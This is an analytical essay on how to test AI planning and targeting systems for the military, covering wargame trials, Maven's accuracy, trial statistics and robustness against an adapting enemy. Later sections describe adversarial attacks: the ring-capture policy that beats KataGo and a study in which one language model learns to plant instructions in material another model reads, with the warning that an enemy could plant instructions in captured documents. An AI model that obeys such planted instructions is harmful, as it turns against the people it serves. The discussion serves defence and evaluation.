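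Fog of war is harder to add to a wargame than artillery. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the US Department of the Air Force, said on 30 November that nobody there really knows how to incorporate it, even for their own side. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Niewood plans to use the same AI tools to explore plans for both sides, though he also warned that adversaries may think differently. If one tool plans for both sides, a plan may do well only because the simulated enemy plans the same way.

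Many wargames rely on an umpire to decide what each move achieves, and some umpires are now language models. In November 2025, 32 officers at the US Army Command and General Staff College used one to play nine turns in under three hours. Teams working by hand managed two turns at most. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) reports that the officers had to step in when the model predicted too few losses or underestimated enemy missiles, and that earlier versions had favoured the friendly side. It also suggests that the nine turns were equivalent to 900, because the model ran hundreds of random variations within each. Repetition averages out chance, but it doesn't correct a bias such as underestimating enemy missiles, which would affect all 900 turns.

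The results also depend on how much freedom the umpire has. In *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Epstein (2026) had AI judges rule again on 378 player actions from an exercise with an AI umpire, keeping the dice rolls fixed. Running the same judge twice changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes when the judges could only adjust a number from the rulebook, and 14 to 16 percent when they set the number themselves.

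A panel of four judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out. Comparing only the totals would therefore miss most of the disagreement. The players followed a script in an exercise about a computer intrusion, so the percentages may not apply to a land battle. Epstein also measured only how much the rulings changed, so the study can't show which rulings were right.

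### Officers as graders

Experienced officers can notice when a plan lacks artillery, but they also disagree with one another. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what its orders require before it proposes a plan. Experts wrote ten fictional crises and 1,257 pass-or-fail items for grading the models' briefs. When four qualified planners graded the same 190 items, their agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They split two against two on 26 of the items.

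An AI judge graded all the briefs. It agreed with the planners about as well as they agreed with one another, but it agreed with them least on the most serious mistakes. Confusing wording may partly explain this, since a "pass" on those items meant the mistake was present. The best model got 62 percent of the items right. No human staff wrote a brief for comparison, so nobody knows whether a good staff would have scored higher or lower.

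Graders may also mark down a good plan because it is unfamiliar. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake, and AlphaGo won the game. The result of a Go game can show that experts misjudged a move, but graders have no result to check their judgment against when a plan is never carried out.

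Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a staff-college trial in which fourteen student officers prepared a mission-analysis brief in about five hours, and two students with AI agents produced one in two hours. The AI brief was scored by how closely it matched the human one, with 100 percent meaning an exact match, so the score could not show that the AI brief was better. It scored 60 percent, or 90 percent without the slides that relied heavily on maps and diagrams. The article rates the AI's problem and mission statements as clearer than the students' own, but under this scoring a clearer statement could only lower the score.

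Familiarity can also favour a machine, because language models write fluently in the vocabulary of military doctrine. According to the U.S. Army War College's *Can AI Pass the US Army War College*, ChatGPT and Gemini each earned an A-minus in the college's comprehensive examination, and no faculty member failed any of the commercial models that took it. However, the examiners graded strategic thinking, use of course concepts and communication, and an officer could do well on all three but still choose the wrong crossing.

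Testers could reduce both biases by rewriting human and machine plans in the same format and hiding which is which. They could then have a skilled opponent, free to act as he likes, fight against each plan, so that the result would not depend on anyone's opinion of the plan.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published some of the few direct comparisons between human and machine plans, from a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

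In the second experiment, in July 2025, six companies and a team of military programmers had two weeks to build software that picks the best available weapon for a given target. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, then worked on such problems with and without the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, says in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster than humans and produced thirty times as many, with similar error rates. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised this above 90 percent. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle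 Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports a gain in accuracy in its title, but its text describes the software's accuracy only as "on par with human performance".

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the programme, was more reserved. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said that the software produced ten options in about 8 seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes, but that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example was a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software chose without allowing for cloud. He thought the teams had had too little time to build in checks, and he expected humans to keep vetting the output for the foreseeable future. His numbers also differ from Ohlund's, since they amount to a 120-fold gain in speed but only about three times as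 many options. The two officers may have had different tools or runs in mind.

The third experiment, in September 2025, came closer to the colonel's problem. Software from seven teams competed against American, Canadian and British personnel to produce whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The humans took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

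A lead of 49 points is unlikely to be luck unless there were very few plans. But the contest was uneven, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the humans unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The winning company had reformatted all the briefing material so that its software could use it. Professional planners are unlikely to get half their ordinary work wrong, so the setting probably explains much of the humans' 48 percent. Ohlund added that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

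Comparing the best machine with humans in general also overstates the machine's advantage. If seven equally good tools each produce valid plans 80 percent of the time, and each submits 30 plans, the top scorer will, by luck, average about 89 percent. A fairer test would be to try the winning tool again on new problems, or compare it with the best human team.

The colonel mainly wants to know which of her three crossings is best, and even a fair result of this kind wouldn't show that. It measures the share of plans that pass a viability check, meaning only that they could work, and all three crossings may be viable.

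### Trials in 2026

The newer trials have produced more figures for speed than for quality. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in a larger experiment called MASH. Ohlund said afterwards that the data were still being analysed but that early trends showed much faster decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). One captain said his team could complete five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier.

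Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a research official who saw a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of plans during the second week. By then the operators had had a week's practice, and the developers, who sat directly behind them, had been changing the tools in response to their comments. This is a good way to build software, but the results are a poor measure of it because the people who judged the tools had also helped to shape them. The Air Force ran another DASH in July, according to its *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that event's findings on workload and cooperation between the services but gives no figure for the quality of the plans.

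The army has tried out a planning tool called COA-GPT at Fort Irwin in California. It could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, was less enthusiastic about such uses. His brigade had language models in every staff section during a demanding exercise in April 2026, but he left courses of action to his human staff. He explained in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that the models "don't really understand three-dimensional space".

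Bell judged language models without a measured comparison, and other kinds of planning software may handle terrain better. But he found language models useful for drafting orders. They helped the brigade send a first warning order in under half an hour, which left the staff more time for wargaming. So a system might improve a brigade's results without producing a better plan than the staff, and a trial that only compared plans would not measure that improvement.

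Surveying users cannot replace measuring outcomes. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, describe four exercises at the US Marine Corps' staff college in which some students had a language model. The college tracked how often they used it and asked what they thought of its answers. Fewer students used it in the later stages of planning, but those who did rated its answers more highly. Chapa and Cantu suggest that persistence brought better results, but the ratings may also have risen because students who were getting poor answers stopped using the model.

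In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights. The program was always given its opponent's exact position, which no real aircraft has, and it made head-on gun attacks that pilots' training rules forbid as too dangerous. In 2023 an AI-controlled F-16 flew against a crewed one in the air, but officials would not say which had won.

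Five straight wins are not conclusive, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the program's true win rate runs from 48 percent to 100 percent. The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true value in at least 95 percent of repeated trials. This interval also applies only to that pilot in that simulator.

### How many exercises would be enough

The same arithmetic applies to planning systems. Say an army runs 80 exercises with real brigades. In 40 of them the brigade follows the machine's plan, and it wins 30. In the other 40 the brigade follows its staff's plan, and it wins 24. The machine leads by 75 percent to 60 percent, or 15 points. The standard error of that lead, a measure of how much it would vary by chance between trials of this size, is:

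√(0.75 × 0.25/40 + 0.60 × 0.40/40) ≈ 0.103

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about −5 points to +35, so the machine could be far better than the staff or slightly worse.

To find out how many exercises would settle the matter, testers choose the power they want, which is the chance that the trial will detect a lead that really exists. For 80 percent power and a true lead of 15 points, the number of exercises on each side is:

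(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.15² ≈ 149

That makes about 300 exercises in total. A large training centre like the one Bell's brigade used hosts roughly ten brigades a year, so the exercises would take about 30 years, and the software would be obsolete long before they ended. If the true lead were half as large, each side would need more than 600 exercises.

Testers can save some effort by testing the machine's and the staff's plans on the same scenarios. Only the scenarios that one wins and the other loses then show a difference between them. If the machine wins 30 of 40 scenarios and the staff wins 24, the machine might have won six that the staff lost and lost none that the staff won. If the two were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur about 3 percent of the time. But the same totals could come from 12 scenarios that only the machine won and 6 that only the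 staff won, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 24 percent of the time. Testers should therefore publish the result of each scenario, not just the totals.

They should also be careful about what they count as a separate case. The 6,000 solutions in the second DASH experiment answered only about 20 problems, and a tool that misunderstands a problem may get all 300 answers to it wrong. If answers to the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, the 6,000 solutions carry about as much information as 40 independent ones (6,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.5) ≈ 40).

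The colonel's record of 71 successes against 58, in 100 simulated battles each, gives a lead of 13 points with an interval from just below 0 to 26. Her army could easily narrow that interval by running more battles. With 10,000 on each side and the same success rates, it would shrink to between about 12 and 14 points. But it would still describe only results in the simulator, and more runs wouldn't correct for any artillery the simulator leaves out. An army can run thousands of artificial battles or a few realistic ones, and the realistic ones are most useful for checking whether the simulator tends to get the winners right.

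### Rare failures

Even a trial that established a higher success rate might be too small to show how often the machine makes disastrous errors. If a system makes no serious error in 300 independent test cases, its true error rate could still be about 1 percent, because a system with that rate would get through 300 cases without an error about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the statistical rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after n cases without a failure is roughly 3/n. Across the 13,000 or so targets that American forces struck in Iran, an error rate of 1 percent would mean about 130 serious errors.

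Averages can hide such failures. Suppose a staff's plans lose 40 soldiers in every battle, while a machine's plans lose 25 in 98 battles out of 100 and 600 in the other two. The machine's average loss is 36.5 soldiers, below the staff's 40. A commander might still refuse the machine's plans, since losing 600 soldiers could destroy her brigade as a fighting force. She might also never learn of the danger, because a trial of 40 battles has about a 45 percent chance of including no battle with 600 losses. The machine's average loss in that trial would be 25, compared with the staff's 40.

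Human staffs also make disastrous mistakes, but different staffs tend to make different ones. If twenty brigades use the same software, a single flaw can spoil twenty plans on the same day. A machine may also fail where a human would not, as with the infrared weapon and the cloud, so reviewers who look for the usual human mistakes may miss the failure.

For these reasons a test should report serious errors separately from the overall score. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did this, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the fewest of the wrong moves that the experts had listed, about three per brief, but came only fifth for covering what a brief should contain. A commander who mainly feared a disaster might prefer GPT-6 Astra to the model with the highest score.

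### What official guidance asks for

Under the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, each system should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout its life. The relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods and data should be open to audit. The principles do not require an explanation for every output.

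Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, make a more detailed proposal in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Developers would state a claim and support it with a structured argument and evidence. The main claim is always that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. Everyone from testers to senior decision-makers should be able to see what evidence supports the claim. Approval should also depend on continued testing, at intervals or after events that might have changed the system's performance.

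This is close to what London asks of medical AI, but it also requires somebody to say which risks are acceptable. A claim for the colonel's system might be that, when a brigade makes an opposed river crossing, the system's first choice succeeds more often than a competent staff's without causing more civilian deaths. If the simulator is sound, her simulation results support the claim about success, but not the one about civilian deaths.

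Kapusta and colleagues admit that testers often cannot collect enough data to cover every foreseeable condition, and that nobody can test a neural network exhaustively. They regard explainability as one way to control the risks, since a user who can see why a system gave an output may avoid some accidents. On that view, the less an army can test a system, the more it needs explanations or another safeguard.

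The framework is a proposal, and its value would depend on who judged the evidence. The US Congress created an independent office in 1983 to oversee realistic testing of major weapons. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered its staff cut to 46 people, about half the previous number.

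## Judging whether tested accuracy holds in a new situation against an adapting enemy

Even if the colonel's system had done well against a competent staff in a fair trial with a realistic simulator, its accuracy would have been measured in other battles. Her river may be higher than any in the trial, or the enemy may have studied how her army plans and placed his guns to exploit flaws in that planning.

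An adapting enemy calls for different precautions than a natural hazard does, because he can deliberately exploit a classifier's weaknesses. If he learns that snow spoils the images the classifier relies on, he can wait for snow before moving his tanks.

### When conditions change by chance

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train and test a system and the cases it handles in use. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an example in 2021. An experimental target-recognition program did well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in images taken at an oblique angle. Engineers then gave it data from a different sensor, in which it had to find several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was 90 percent. Simpson blamed the training data, according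 to Defense One's report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

These are rounded figures from a general's remarks ("maybe about 25 percent"), and the report gives neither the number of images nor the score under the original conditions. Military Times has since described the 25 percent as accuracy "in real conditions", but it came from a test. The gap between 25 and 90 percent is wide enough to matter even if both numbers are rough, because an officer who would ignore a program known to be right one time in four might order a strike after seeing "90 percent" on the screen.

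In that test, the new camera angle changed the images but not which objects counted as missiles. Sometimes the meaning of the same images changes instead. For example, a column of fuel lorries moving at night may have meant that an attack was coming, until the enemy began moving all his fuel at night to avoid drones. If x is the system's input and y is the right answer, the new camera angle changed P(x), the mix of inputs, and the new fuel routine changed P(y | x), the chance of an attack given the input.

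The distinction matters for detecting the change. Engineers can spot a different angle by comparing new images with old ones. But tonight's fuel column looks exactly like last year's, so nobody can detect the new routine from the images alone, and it becomes apparent only when the predicted attacks don't come.

### Maven's accuracy in different places

Maven's published accuracy figures vary widely with place and weather. The programme's first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began in the Middle East, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven was roughly 60 percent accurate overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Military Times repeats those figures and adds that Maven's accuracy fell below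 30 percent in adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. It also mentions that the algorithms had trouble with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, but gives no percentage for either.

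These numbers don't form a trend. The testers probably used different objects, images and rules for counting an answer as correct, though the fall from 80 percent to 60 might mean that Maven got worse. The comparison with analysts is also incomplete because Military Times gives no separate figure for analysts in bad weather. If fog cut their accuracy from 84 percent to 20, an army fighting in fog would do better with Maven.

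The figures are also old for this technology, and later accounts have covered volume more than accuracy. Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026), which drew on Manson's reporting. At the same error rate, that increase would produce five times as many errors. How well Maven performs in battle was still an open question in March 2026, when *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discussed a war in Iran whose key details remained largely hidden.

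Critics have blamed overreliance on AI for civilian deaths in the Iran war. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports this claim alongside the bombing of the Minab school, which killed over 170 people, mostly students. US officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible, but that finding doesn't establish whether software chose the target. Even if a software error were proven, nobody could calculate an accuracy rate from one case.

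### Accuracy over which cases?

An overall accuracy figure is a weighted average, so it changes when the mix of cases changes, even if the software stays the same. If 10 percent of the images used to measure Maven's 60 percent accuracy were taken in bad weather, and Maven got 30 percent of those right, then it must have got about 63 percent right in good weather, since 0.9 × 63.3 + 0.1 × 30 ≈ 60. In a winter campaign where half the images are taken in bad weather, its accuracy would be 0.5 × 63.3 + 0.5 × 30, or about 47 percent.

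A commander can avoid this error by asking for the figures for each condition, but she then has to decide which conditions matter. The colonel's system won 71 of its 100 simulated battles, but only 11 of the 30 near villages. Suppose 9 of those 30 also involved a river, 2 of the 9 also had artillery on high ground, and neither of the 2 took place while the river was in flood. If she counts only battles that match hers on all four conditions, she has none to judge by, but if she counts all 100, she includes many that have little to do with hers.

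Philosophers call this choice the reference class problem, which is closely related to the generality problem for reliabilism. It makes sense to consider only the differences that probably affect the result. A village probably matters because it limits where guns can fire and where vehicles can go, while the day of the week probably doesn't. Even a commander who accepts London's argument needs some causal knowledge to judge which differences matter, though far less than she would need to explain why the system chose the centre.

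If the system does equally well on wet and dry ground over thousands of test runs, the colonel can probably stop worrying about rain. The testers should choose how to group the battles before they see the results. Otherwise an officer who already favours the centre can keep dividing up the record until he finds a group of battles in which the system did brilliantly.

### Warning signs and their limits

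The obvious warning sign is the system's own confidence, but the Air Force program shows why it can fail. Many classifiers calculate confidence with a formula called softmax. The network gives each possible label a score, and the formula converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If the scores are 5 for a missile launcher, 2 for a lorry and 1 for a bus, the launcher gets:

e⁵ / (e⁵ + e² + e¹) ≈ 0.94

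A haystack that produced the same scores would also be labeled a launcher at 94 percent. The percentage measures how far one label is ahead of the others, not how much the object resembles anything in the training data.

Engineers can add a separate detector that warns the user when an input is too different from the training data. This works for some changes, but "different" is hard to define for images with millions of pixels. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than those photographs. No such detector would react to the fuel lorries, since they look the same as before.

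Another approach is to train several models separately and treat disagreement among them as a warning. If three rank the centre first and two rank it last, the staff have good reason to recheck the ranking. Agreement is less informative, because five models trained without overhead images may all make the same mistake about a missile seen from above.

A classifier's recent results are better evidence than its confidence, because they would reveal a change in what its inputs mean as well as in how they look. Suppose a classifier has been right 90 percent of the time, and its users decide to stop and investigate whenever 6 or fewer of its last 10 checked answers are right. If its accuracy is still 90 percent, a given group of ten has about a 1 percent chance of triggering a false alarm. If its accuracy has dropped to 60 percent, the chance of an alarm is about 62 percent. But the users must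 first find out the truth in ten cases, some of which may be strikes. A colonel deciding whether to cross a river makes that decision only once, so there is no series of results to check.

She also has her staff, who can see without any software that it is snowing or the river is flooding. People are better at noticing obviously strange conditions than errors that look ordinary. In the Air Force planning experiment where software chose an infrared weapon for cloudy weather, the mistakes were subtle, and Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that these take more expertise to catch.

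Catching them also takes time. GZERO Media reports Manson's view that targeting now moves so fast that the military is quietly losing the ability to cross-check it. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

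### Average and worst-case performance

Results against test opponents may be the wrong measure when the enemy can choose his response. Let u(s, o) be the chance that a brigade succeeds when it follows strategy s and the enemy follows strategy o. Average performance is the mean of u(s, o) over the opponents in the test. Worst-case performance is the lowest value of u(s, o) over all strategies the enemy could follow, which is the brigade's chance of success against the best counter to s.

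In this simplified example, a brigade can cross a river by one of two routes, and the enemy can guard only one. The figures are the brigade's chances of success.

| Brigade's choice | Enemy guards the north | Enemy guards the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Cross in the north | 30% | 80% |
| Cross in the centre | 90% | 40% |

Suppose the simulated enemy guards the north in 80 percent of the test battles. A system that always chooses the centre will succeed in 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 percent of them. A system that always chooses the north will succeed in only 40 percent. The first system does better in these tests, but a real enemy who discovers that the brigade always goes through the centre will guard it, and the brigade's chance of success will fall to 40 percent.

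The brigade could instead choose its route by tossing a coin. It would then succeed 60 percent of the time whichever route the enemy guarded, and no strategy in this game can guarantee more. Game theorists call the difference between the best guarantee and a strategy's worst case its exploitability. Exploitability here is 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points for always choosing the centre and zero for tossing the coin.

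Against the test opponents, however, the coin succeeds 60 percent of the time, 20 percentage points less than always choosing the centre. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) notes that, in general, an unexploitable strategy gives up what a player could have won from a weak opponent. Scoring systems only against fixed opponents is the opposite mistake. According to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), this can reward brittle programs that exploit particular flaws in those opponents but are themselves exploitable.

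The coin toss also suggests that a commander does not always need a reason specific to the case. There is a good reason to toss the coin, but once it has landed on north, there is no further reason to go north instead of through the centre. If there were one, the enemy might work it out too.

Researchers can calculate worst-case performance exactly in small games. In larger ones, they estimate it by training an opponent specifically to beat the system being tested. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes this method for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Opponents trained against an early version of Solly won about 1.0 unit per round, while those trained against more advanced versions won about 0.25, so worst-case performance can improve with training. But these estimates are optimistic, because a stronger opponent might have won more.

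### How superhuman Go programs lost

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing enormous numbers of games against itself and was far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. The rules are fixed and nothing is hidden, so Go would seem a good setting for a program without serious weaknesses.

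KataGo stayed fixed while the new program played it repeatedly and learned from the results. The new program could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see the network's weights. Training the new program took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Their first attack made KataGo end the game too early. When the researchers added a rule that prevented this, the attacking program lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it learned to steer KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. This attacker won 97 percent of 1,000 games against an unprotected KataGo that searched far enough ahead to be superhuman. KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games when it used vastly more search, at over an hour per move on ordinary high-end hardware.

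The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs. In the games the attacker won, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Anyone relying on that estimate for a warning would have had no time to react. People had been playing against KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

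One team member, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90 percent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program without help from software.

### Defences and later results

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions that contained the ring. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of 400 games against the improved version.

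Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own remedy, the extra training positions. A newly trained attacker won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply. The second was a nine-round arms race, which repeatedly trained a defender against an attacker and then an attacker against the improved defender. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games to earlier attackers. But the last attacker won 42 percent even against deep search, and another attacker, trained from an earlier starting point with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent against moderate search.

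Finally, they built a program around a different kind of neural network to check whether the original design was the cause. The new program lost 78 percent of its games to an attacker trained against it.

The defences did help. The attacker that won 81 percent of games against moderate search won only 4 percent when the defender searched eight times as much. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, stresses that new attacks on the defended programs took more computing power to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources, but the attackers kept learning.

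In *GPT-Red* (2026), one language model learned to plant instructions in material that another model would read, while the second model learned to resist them. The defender's resistance to attacks it had not trained on rose almost steadily, but later versions of the attacker were also better at breaking nearly every version of the defender. A model that reads intelligence reports could face the same kind of attack, since an enemy can plant instructions in documents and messages he expects his opponent to capture.

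*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote attacks and defences for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot over eight rounds. In the fifth and sixth rounds of the humanoid experiment, the attackers shifted towards targeting the new defence. Each machine had only one run, so the pattern might not repeat, but it is a reason to test a safeguard as rigorously as the system it protects.

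In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won two games out of three against KataGo in an official match after months of studying the program. He had a two-stone handicap in his favour, and in the deciding game he played calmly for territory from a starting position that gave him an estimated 99 percent chance of winning. Judging by The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he did not use the ring attack. He would not claim that he could beat KataGo consistently even with the handicap. The match is evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength, but little evidence of how the program would fare against an opponent trained to exploit it.

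### How far the Go results apply to war

The attackers in the Go research could practise without limit against a copy of the program, which an enemy army might be unable to do. When Wang and colleagues used their attacker on two other strong programs without training it further, it won only 6.1 percent of games against one and 3.5 percent against the other. An army therefore gains some protection by keeping its planning system secret. But an enemy might steal a copy, capture a laptop or practise on a commercial model that the system resembles. He might also learn by watching, as the Go player did from game records, and he would have more to observe if twenty brigades used the same software.

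In other respects, a military planning system is harder to defend than a Go program. A Go player can only place a stone or pass, and both sides see the whole board. An enemy army can build decoys, send false radio messages, jam a sensor or do something that no simulator allows. If Go programs with superhuman average performance remain exploitable, strong average performance in a simulator is no evidence that a planning system would be safe against a clever opponent.

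Testing with random faults isn't enough either. A planning system might cope well when an army switches off 10 percent of its sensors at random, but fail when an enemy switches off the three that cover the road it plans to use. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker removed some of the moves available to a game-playing program. With no defence, the program averaged −2.45 under attack. Training with moves removed at random improved this to −1.82. Training on a set of lasting random removals gave −2.64, slightly worse than no defence.

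None of this shows that the staff's plan is safer, because armies have long deceived human staffs too. The useful comparison is between the machine's worst case and the staff's, but nobody seems to have measured either for military planning. In Go, Tseng and colleagues found that none of their defended programs was as robust as a human. Amateurs could also easily learn to see the threat from the ring. A competent officer who examines the plan would catch many military weaknesses if they are this visible, but a tired officer could easily miss them if they are more like an infrared sensor under cloud.

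### Does a new situation call for reasons?

A success rate supports a recommendation only in cases like the tested ones. Many people conclude that a commander in an unfamiliar situation needs to understand why the plan should work. That conclusion also assumes that reasons are a more reliable guide than test records in unfamiliar cases, which is only sometimes true.

Tested accuracy holds in a new situation when the causes are stable and well understood. The engineers' calculation for the northern bridge is an example, because the same physical laws apply to the steel under a vehicle heavier than any that has crossed before.

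A faithful explanation, one that matches what produced the output, can also reveal a premise that the enemy may have faked. Suppose the colonel's system ranks the centre first mainly because radio signals place the enemy's reserve 40 kilometres away. Anyone with a few transmitters can fake those signals. If she knows the ranking depends on them, she can send a drone to look for the reserve. Without the explanation, her staff would have to guess which of several hundred reports to check in the two hours they have. If the explanation wrongly credited the terrain, she would send the drone to the wrong place.

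Her staff can get some of this benefit without seeing inside the system. They could change the reserve's distance in the input to 10 kilometres, rerun the program and see whether the centre drops to last. This is a limited explanation, because it shows that an input matters but not how the system uses it. The test works best when the staff already suspect the right report, and it may miss a deception spread across many reports.

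But reasons can fail in new situations too. Before the October 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack without enough long-range aircraft or missiles to threaten Israel's air force and cities, which it did not yet have, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This clear explanation was known as "the concept", and the part about Egypt drew on good secret information about what Egyptian leaders had believed.

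By late 1972, however, President Anwar Sadat had decided on a more limited war that did not require long-range bombers. His army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles. When Egyptian troops massed along the canal the following autumn, the intelligence chiefs judged that they were there for an exercise, a belief Egypt had encouraged by holding exercises repeatedly. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, and Israel began a large-scale call-up of its reserves only that morning.

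The concept would have satisfied most demands for an explanation. It was stated in military terms that anyone could follow, and it had recently seemed to pass a test. In the spring of 1973, Egyptian preparations raised fears of war, but the intelligence chief judged war unlikely, and no war came. His success made it easier to dismiss the warnings in October.

A forecast based only on past cases would probably have failed too. If Egypt had massed troops 20 times without attacking, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, would put the chance of an attack the next time at 1 in 22, or about 5 percent. The troop movements looked familiar, but their meaning had changed, as with the fuel lorries.

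The case still gives some support to those who want forecasts to come with reasons. The concept had a stated premise, that Egypt would wait for the aircraft, so somebody could have asked whether Egypt's leaders still planned to wait. A bare forecast of 5 percent would have given them no premise to question. But people may not check a premise even when they can, and a convincing explanation can make them less inclined to. In the days before the attack, Soviet families left Egypt and Syria in a hurry. An analyst with no theory about Egyptian aircraft might have taken that more seriously than one who was sure there would be no war.

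An unfamiliar situation is a good reason to trust the system's record less, and also to trust the staff's theories less if those theories came from the same familiar cases. An explanation helps most when it identifies something the colonel can check in the time she has.

### Remedies that need no explanation

An army can protect itself to some extent without understanding its software. The simplest way, which London proposes, is to limit a system to the conditions in which it has done well. The Air Force could have restricted its target-recognition program to oblique images until it had tested the program on images taken from above. Such limits can even improve results. The colonel's system won 60 of its 70 battles in open country, and her staff won 18 of their 30 near villages. An army that followed the system in open country and the staff near villages would have won 78 of the 100 battles,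 compared with 71 for the system alone and 58 for the staff alone.

That figure slightly overstates how well the rule works, because it comes from the same battles used to devise the rule, so testers should confirm it on new ones. The limit also leaves the colonel without the system's help, since one of her three routes runs past a village. Limits protect well against weather but less well against deception, because an enemy can make an unfamiliar situation look familiar.

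Adversarial testing, in which testers act as the enemy and try to make the system fail, addresses deception more directly. Kapusta and colleagues call for such testing against deceptive data, and they warn that separate teams can miss a weakness that falls outside each team's job. For example, one team may check network security while another checks that the machinery is safe, and neither may notice that a false sensor reading produces a disastrous recommendation.

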